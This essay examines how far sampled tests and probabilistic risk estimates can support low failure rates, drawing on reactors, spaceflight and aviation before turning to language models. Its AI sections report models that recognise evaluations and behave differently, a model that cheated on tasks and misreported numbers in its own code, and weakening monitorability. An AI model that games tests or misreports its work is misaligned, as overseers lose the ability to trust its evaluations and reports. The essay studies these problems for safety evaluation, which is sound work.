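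Reactors have none of these advantages. The world had only about 400 in 2011, of many different designs, and builders adapt even those of the same design to each site. After an accident, experts elsewhere explain that their own reactors are different. Downer points out that this reasoning would also rule out using one design's accident-free years as evidence that another is safe. Downer's later book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to deep-sea drilling platforms and nuclear deterrence.

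### Does the explanation hold?

Downer's test case is Concorde, which broke with most conventions of airliner design. It made about 50,000 flights and crashed once, in 2000, and Downer concludes that it was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. A single crash is weak evidence for this, because the 95% confidence interval for Concorde's crash rate runs from about 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000. A rate of 1 in 2 million would have been good for any airliner of its day.

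Rockets provide better evidence because they fail more often. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares rockets' total risk early in a programme with the part that came from known causes. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. Delta's total risk was about equal to its known risk from the start. It grew out of an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and engineers had replaced Thor's unreliable parts. Each rocket's risk typically halved over about 40 flights as engineers fixed the causes that showed up, which is what Downer's account would lead us to expect.

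Other scholars have been less worried about the limits of tests. Walter Vincenti described engineering as a search for what is useful rather than what is true, and Edward Constant observed that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer agrees but replies that "most of the time" isn't enough for a reactor or an airliner.

Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composite materials as a radical innovation, although airliners have stayed safe. Downer answers that this only shows how conservative the industry's idea of innovation is. That reply makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can call a new design an old one after it has proved safe. A fair test would require researchers to settle on a measure of novelty before looking at the accident record.

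The record also confirms less than Downer suggests. *Safety Report on the Treatment of Safety-Critical Systems in Transport Airplanes* (2006), from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, examines four crashes between 1994 and 2001 in which a critical system failed catastrophically. Together they killed 715 people. American airlines flew very roughly 120 million hours in those years. Aviation's overall target of one system-related catastrophe in ten million hours would have allowed about 12 such crashes, so the industry beat its target. But a good total can't confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for any particular system, because the total can be low even if a few of those figures are badly wrong, as long as most are cautious. The NTSB's investigations revealed weaknesses in the safety assessments that nobody could have inferred from the number of crashes.

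### Judging people instead of machines

Regulators who can't measure an aircraft's reliability directly can still judge the people who build it, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. The FAA appoints experienced engineers employed by the manufacturers to check designs on its behalf. There were about three of these engineers for every FAA certification employee in 1980 and eleven in 1992. A 1993 audit found that they did 90% to 95% of the regulatory work. The FAA conceded in its own review that when Boeing developed a new flight management system for the 747-400, FAA staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute much to the test requirements.

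Other regulators work similarly. One who worked for Britain's Ministry of Defence told an interviewer that a single organisation could contain groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others that were fine for safety-critical work.

Critics see a conflict of interest in letting a company's employees approve its products. Several official reviews concluded that manufacturers also want safe aircraft, because crashes ruin their business. After a series of accidents involving the DC-10, airlines cancelled their options to buy more, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument partly persuasive, but notes that companies also face pressure to certify on time, and that engineers are rarely the best judges of their own work. Still, almost everyone who has studied the arrangement agrees that only the company's employees know enough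 to do the job.

If Downer is right, an approved failure rate partly reflects confidence in a company. It can become less accurate when the company changes, even if the calculation method stays the same.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that an emphasis on numbers "simply displaces, rather than solves, modernity's problem with trust". His *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) traces the same problem through the history of computer proof. In the 1980s a British defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and its promoters advertised it as mathematically proved. A company that had bought rights to the chip sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the claim was misleading, but went out of business before a court could decide what counts as a proof. Specialists also disagreed about which proof programs to trust. Some accepted only those built around a small core,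 while others accepted larger and faster ones. No theorem could settle that choice, so they relied on experience with the tools and confidence in their makers.

### A Shuttle lost every 300 years

Challenger broke apart on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, part of the official investigation, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle varied by a factor of a thousand. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched one every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Benjamin and colleagues collected several later and earlier analyses:

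| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Wiggins's analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Weatherwax's analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Limited risk assessment, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Later full risk assessments | 1 in 161 to 1 in 90 |
| First flight, calculated in hindsight | 1 in 12 |
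| Actual losses | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million by the managers' estimate and about 39% by the engineers'.

There seems to have been little calculation behind the managers' number. NASA wrote in one document that, because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The official responsible for safety at the launch site had instead counted past rockets and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100.

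Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, which officials called a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had intended no erosion at all, so any erosion was already a failure. Downer is more forgiving, arguing that complex machines always depart from predictions in many small ways and that engineers couldn't have known in advance which departure would be fatal. This may excuse their misjudgement of the seals, but it doesn't excuse the figure of 1 in 100,000. That figure was inconsistent with the record of past rockets, which anyone could check without understanding the seals.

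After the accident, the National Research Council spent 14 months auditing NASA's risk assessments. It recommended probabilistic methods after finding that NASA relied too heavily on qualitative judgement, according to *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. NASA started using these methods again, although they gave a much higher risk than the managers' figure. This counts against the idea that institutions adopt only convenient numbers, though NASA changed its approach only after a disaster.

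A detailed risk assessment would have helped before Challenger, but it would still have been too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk at the time was about five times what such an assessment would have shown. It would have underestimated the risk from booster failures and from foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the Shuttle, which is what destroyed Columbia in 2003.

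*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) looked back over the programme and found that the risk barely fell during the first 25 flights. Most of the improvement came in steps after the two accidents, when engineers knew what to fix. The risk also rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, because more debris then hit the Shuttle.

At a steady risk of 1 in 12, the Shuttle had only about a 12% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, so NASA had been lucky. The later estimates of around 1 in 100 remain largely untested. The Shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without a loss, but by the rule of three, that shows only that the risk was below about 1 in 7.

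### Three melted cores

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that an American reactor would suffer a core melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2014 the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. Other counts range from one per 1,300 to one per 3,600, partly because three reactors melted at Fukushima.

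At the study's rate, 15,000 reactor-years would produce an average of 0.75 accidents. The chance of three or more would be about 4%, so the estimate was probably too low, but three events are too few to tell by how much. They are compatible with any rate from about one in 24,000 reactor-years to one in 1,700. The comparison also applies an American estimate to reactors everywhere, including the Soviet design at Chernobyl.

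The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number, because they show that the risk models were incomplete. At Three Mile Island, poor control room instruments kept the operators from understanding what was happening, a problem left out of the study's calculation of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses didn't yet cover.

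Benjamin and colleagues therefore attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. One accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's figure, so its arithmetic may have been sound for the accidents it considered. But people who live near a reactor need to know the total risk, including the accidents the analysts left out.

People disagree even about whether Fukushima shows that the numbers were wrong. Benjamin and colleagues accept that it may have been a rare event that the analysts had accounted for. Downer blames a mistaken assumption about the largest possible earthquake, and therefore the largest tsunami. The designers planned the sea defences using this assumption, and the regulators checked them using the same one, so the check couldn't reveal the error. The safety assessment had also wrongly assumed that the backup generators would fail independently of each other.

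Nobody could have tested the study's estimate in 1975. By the rule of three, confirming a rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years would take 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. Almost 40 years later, the world had accumulated about a quarter of that.

### An assumption about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor caused an automatic function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In its safety assessment, Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

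That assumption allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor, because the rules let a major failure happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one and let a single fault cause it. US investigators later found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the tail, but hadn't simulated the sensor fault that would make it do so. On the real flights, the same fault also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to sort out at once.

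The mistake was in comparing the sensor's failure rate with the wrong limit, not in the arithmetic, so a more accurate rate would not have exposed it. The NTSB had described this weakness in 2006. It found that safety assessments left out failures in how people and systems interact. It also found, as Vincent did later, that nobody kept checking the assumptions in service. It was especially concerned about new versions of old designs.

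The MAX was one of these. Its family had been flying since the 1960s, and the crashes are a problem for Downer's theory because a long record and a familiar design didn't prevent them. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls the crashes avoidable and sees them as a sign that Boeing's culture had declined. Downer adds that no regulator can define exactly what counts as a "light modification", so the manufacturer's judgement always matters. On this view, Boeing's long record reflected its earlier engineers' good judgement about such changes and was a poor guide to their successors' decisions.

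### Numbers that nobody could check first

No comparable airline industry has followed aviation's other safety rules without the probability calculations, so nobody can measure what the calculations added to safety. They could have helped even if they were inaccurate, because engineers working through a fault tree have to look for ways that two safeguards might fail together.

Analysts can pool many predictions to check their calibration, which is how closely the predicted rate of events matches the actual rate. If they give each of 5,000 independent systems a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a year, about five should fail. If 25 fail, the estimates are too low by a factor of about five on average, though the total doesn't show which ones are wrong.

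Benjamin and colleagues used past errors to suggest a correction. For a new system that uses new technology, and whose developers are under pressure to meet a budget or schedule, they recommend adding about four times the calculated risk. A result of 1 in 1,000 then becomes 1 in 200. Under extreme time pressure, they would add as much as nine times the calculated risk. They would add nothing once the same system, or an equivalent one, has completed at least 125 flights or other operating cycles and its risk has clearly levelled off.

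These corrections come mostly from rockets, which failed often enough for people to discover what the models had missed. They are little help with a claim of one failure in a billion hours. If the analysts have overlooked a single cause of failure that arises once in a million hours, the true risk is about a thousand times their figure, and multiplying that figure by five or ten would still leave it about a hundred times too low or more.

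## What can testing by sampling show about an advanced AI model?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes a reply by repeatedly choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), usually at random, with probabilities that it calculates from the text so far. Developers can rarely prove that such a model meets a requirement, so they rely mostly on testing by sampling. *Science of Safe AI* notes that formal verification scales badly and often can't handle requirements about meaning, because nobody can write them as formulas.

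Suppose a developer sends a new model 10,000 prompts and finds no harmful reply. By the rule of three, the model fails on at most about 3 prompts in 10,000, with 95% confidence. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). If each of them sent one such prompt a week, that bound would allow anywhere from zero to 360,000 failures a week. To lower the bound to one failure a week, the developer would need 3.6 billion tests without a harmful reply, equal to three weeks of prompts from all those users.

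### Which conditions hold

Even the weak bound is valid only if the test prompts resemble real ones, the trials are independent, the model stays the same, somebody can reliably recognise failures, and nobody chooses prompts to cause them.

Most safety tests don't resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the usual test prompts as handwritten, synthetic or selected because they are likely to cause trouble. Tests with these prompts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, and neither do chip simulations filled with awkward cases. A lack of failures on difficult prompts is encouraging only if the prompts include the kinds of difficult requests that users send.

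Independence is easier to arrange. A tester can start every conversation with no context from earlier ones, much as reactor engineers reset a shutdown system between simulated emergencies. But 10,000 rewordings of 100 requests are not 10,000 independent requests. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, are harder to handle because each action changes what the agent sees next. The tester therefore has to count a whole task as one trial, although it may involve hundreds of actions.

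Developers can freeze a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but they keep changing the instructions and tools around it. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, though changes to the instructions may explain some of this. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem when they update their software.

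The judge is usually another language model. If it overlooks a fifth of failures at random, the bound rises only from 3 to 3.75 in 10,000. But if it never recognises a certain kind of failure, the clean record gives no bound for that kind. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming transcripts in which a grader had accused Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating on tasks. The model's explanations sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong, but closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Littlewood and Strigini had warned of similar marking errors in reactor testing.

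Users who want a forbidden answer choose their prompts to get one, so the last condition fails. In Rabin's primality test, the tester chose the numbers used in the test, but an attacker chooses prompts after the developer has finished the model, can keep trying, and can post a successful prompt for others to copy. The closest case in formal methods is the hostile scheduler in a Markov decision process. A model checker can compute the worst case over all of a scheduler's choices, but nobody can compute the worst case over every possible prompt.

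### Noise that the tester adds

A tester can get a bound that holds against some attackers by adding randomness that those attackers don't control. Researchers developed this idea for programs that label pictures. An attacker can often change the label such a program gives by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gave a guarantee for a defence called randomised smoothing, in which the program adds random noise to many copies of the picture, labels each copy and returns the most common label.

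Let *p* be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Moving the original picture a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so *p* can't fall far. In the worst case it stays above one half, and the label survives, for any change smaller than

*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left.

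The program has to estimate *p* from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. *R* is then about 1.37 if pixel values range from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5. An attacker could then change every value in a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture by almost one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale without changing the label.

The method works for any picture and any attacker who stays within the distance, but it shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions of altered pictures that a program consistently gets wrong. *Science of Safe AI* adds that these distances poorly describe how rain, fog or people change real scenes. They suit language even less, because someone can change every word of a request and keep its meaning.

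### Contracts for agents

Some formal-methods researchers want to give agents statistical certificates. One version uses a contract, which states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the contract must hold with at least a stated probability over a set number of steps, at a stated confidence level. Another system learns a Markov chain model of an agent's behaviour and puts error bounds on its risk estimates.

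Bensalem and colleagues propose three checks in sequence. For a care robot, the first compares the robot's plan with the caregiver's instructions and with rules such as not entering rooms during rest periods. The second checks that the robot is approved to work in its current surroundings, and the third monitors its movements. If each check fails at most 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, so the calculation avoids the mistake researchers made when they assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

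Checking a system part by part gives a weaker guarantee for the whole than for any one part. To show that a check fails at most once in a million runs, testers would need about 3 million independent runs of that check without a failure. Bensalem and colleagues list three unsolved problems: estimating these probabilities from runs that aren't independent, keeping the contracts valid when the system's use changes after release, and extending the contracts to several agents working together.

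### Outputs too rare to sample

Engineers who simulate aircraft and cars use importance sampling and splitting to estimate the chance of rare events. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to do the same for very small language models, with one to four layers. They estimated how often a particular token was the model's top choice. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

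The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Another method recorded the model's activations (the numbers it calculates internally) on ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, which could create billions of artificial cases from tens of thousands of real ones. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the better of the two.

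The recombination treats the two parts as independent. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this assumption leads to overestimates for rare outputs, while importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. They also pointed out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. These experiments also used small models.

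Chat models add another source of randomness, because the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models, with no tricks to get round their safety training:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 replies |
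|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test that tries each request once misses most of the requests that can produce a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used a form of importance sampling to avoid generating 10,000 replies. They altered each model's activations so that it gave harmful replies more often, then corrected for the change. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, for which ordinary testing needs 10 to 20 times as many samples. The method needs access to the model's weights, and a language model still has to judge which replies are harmful.

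Small changes in wording greatly affected the estimated risk. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A sample of 10,000 replies is large enough to check the second figure but far too small to confirm the first. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when a user words the same request differently.

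### Extrapolating to more queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small batch of queries how dangerous the worst query in a large batch would be. They measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest elicitation probability should grow as the number of queries increases.

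Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 1 in 100,000. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 13.8 and 11.5, so the second is five-sixths of the first. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm by the same fraction. This gives 9.6 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 7 in 100,000, and 8.0 for 100,000 queries, a probability of about 3 in 10,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in the small batch.

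The researchers tested this forecasting method on then-current Claude models, using machine-written queries that asked how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, about a third of these forecasts were too low. Most of the tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, which is easier to calculate than the chance that it would give any useful instructions.

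The larger batch always came from the same source as the smaller one, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's replies. The forecasts also stopped at 90,000 queries, far short of real use, since 1.2 billion is about 13,000 times as many. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to curves fitted to software bugs.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened after release. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

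1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a grader count each type of misbehaviour, and use the rates as forecasts.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 types of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12, while a standard set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

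The sizes of the rates were harder to predict. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed substantially.

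The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated service and the real one caused most of the largest errors. Developers can fix these differences more easily than they can correct for changes in what users ask.

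Aviation regulators could never make this calibration check on a one-in-a-billion figure, and even here it works only for fairly common failures. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. If 1.2 billion people each sent one message a week, a failure at that rate would still happen 6,000 times a week. The same grader marks the replies before and after release, so if it overlooks a kind of deception both times, the forecast will look accurate.

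Outside evaluators generally can't see users' private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Outsiders could still learn something useful this way, although the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### When a model recognises a test

A pump doesn't behave differently because it is being tested, but an AI model might if it recognises the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and fully limit their pollution only during them. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. A capable language model can often infer from the prompt that it is being tested, without anyone programming it to do so.

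The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, especially when it has a reason or an opportunity not to. Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives figures of 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for a later experimental model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within months.

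Suppose that a model recognises 9,600 of 10,000 test prompts as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 400 prompts provide evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, so the bound on its failure rate in that case rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400. If the model received 1.2 billion prompts a week and took none of them for tests, the results would be compatible with up to 9 million failures a week instead of 360,000. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean results would give a bound. The 96% figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it would otherwise.

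Researchers have found that models sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. According to a summary by ram bharadwaj, researchers at the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute found that newer downloadable models more often mention that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

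But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six OpenAI models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A wrong description moved them in the opposite direction from a correct one. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test of something it does well in practice. Because tests can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is in practice, testers can't correct for the error by adding a fixed safety margin.

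### Removing the clues

Tests built from real conversations most directly address the concern that a model can tell when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every set of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. The similar rates for real and simulated conversations suggest that replaying conversations adds few obvious clues, although a more capable model might notice some that GPT-5.2 missed.

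Agents are harder to test this way, because a tester can't run an unreleased model on live systems to see whether it damages them. Williams and colleagues instead used another language model to simulate the responses of files, commands and websites. At first, a model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after they gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code, examples of past responses and read-only access to outside services.

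Realistic conversations don't help much with dangerous situations that rarely arise, or with abilities that users of the previous model could never try. Testers have to invent scenarios for these, which again gives the model clues that it is being tested. They can measure how much the clues matter by running the same scenario with the model's awareness of the test increased and reduced. If the failure rate stays the same, the results are more likely to apply to real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that developers should publish such comparisons. Anthropic had reported that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

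Developers can also count failures after release, in real situations. For agents, they usually do this by having another model read the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

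## When would a low risk figure for advanced AI deserve belief?

Ten thousand tests without a failure can't show that an AI model fails less than once in a million uses, and they show even less if the model can detect that it is being tested. Anyone who claims a failure rate much lower than tests can support has to derive it from an argument about how the system works. The most ambitious plan is to build AI systems for which that argument is a mathematical proof.

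### A guarantee relative to a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

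One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the verifier has to show that the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

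| Part | Low on the scale | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | 4: formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
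| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can report how much it has left unchecked when it stops, and at level 9 it gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Ordinary testing reaches level 5 at most, even when a program searches for inputs that cause failures.

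A level 9 limit still applies only inside the world model. Suppose engineers prove that a system will be safe for *n* steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the system should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the system takes 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 90%, even if the proof is flawless. To bring the risk down to one in a million over the same number of steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion. The engineers would then need the same kind of figure that aviation struggled to justify, but for a model of the world instead of a machine.

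### Listening to the most cautious theory

One way to handle uncertainty about a world model is to use many candidate models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of models, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of harm can hide a correct warning if most of the models give low estimates. Always accepting the highest estimate can let one absurd model block every action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among the models that remain plausible given the data.

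Suppose an AI proposes an action, and three theories are left:

| Theory | Probability after seeing the data | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of harm is about 0.7%. The method instead goes down the list and keeps each theory whose probability is at least α times the running total. If α is 5%, theory C drops out and the limit on the chance of harm is 1%. If α is 0.5%, theory C stays and the limit is 50%.

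The choice of α determines whether the limit can be trusted. Bengio and colleagues proved that the true theory always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times the theory's starting probability. If the true theory started at 1 in 1,000 and the user wants 99% certainty, α has to be below 1 in 100,000. The list may then include so many strange theories that almost any action is dangerous according to at least one of them. Nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, and if it was zero because nobody had thought of that theory, the theorem guarantees nothing.

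The researchers tried the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that "exploded" if a payout was too high. The safeguard rejected almost every action when α was small, and explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. The program's roughly 1,000 candidate theories always included the true one, which is the condition that would be hardest to meet outside a simulation.

Risk also accumulates across actions. If a safeguard allows actions with a 10% chance of harm, the chance that at least one of 25 such actions causes harm can be 93%. Bengio and colleagues list other problems they haven't solved. For example, a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit the network's mistakes. Something similar may have happened with ACAS Xa, whose developers repeatedly adjusted it against a flawed estimate of collision risk.

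### Can anyone write the world model?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, calls an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds the most substantive criticism. Critics object that biology and chemistry have no complete set of rules. Even with such rules, engineers would need accurate data on starting conditions, such as the state of the cells in a person's body. In the talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds said that one proposal would need the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

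Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This is right, but the resulting risk figure may be too high to reassure anyone.

They also argued that an AI has to carry out complicated plans reliably to be a serious danger, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models must be too. This argument is less convincing, because a guarantee has to cover every plan an attacker could use, and the attacker needs only one that works. The AI's own model of the world may also take a form that nobody can inspect.

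Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, but those in a world model are at least explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. But stating an assumption doesn't ensure that anyone will test it. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX relied on a wrong assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible human behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe under all of them, much as a model checker considers every move by a hostile scheduler. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The guarantee wouldn't cover any behaviour left out of the set. But if the set included everything a person might do after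 reading a message, the verifier would reject almost every message, because almost any message could lead to harm.

People who believe the guarantee still have good reason to monitor the AI in use, because the guarantee depends on the world model, which could be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest switching to a trustworthy backup system if there are signs that it is. Another commenter in the same discussion therefore went too far in thinking that monitoring, though an excellent idea, would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee.

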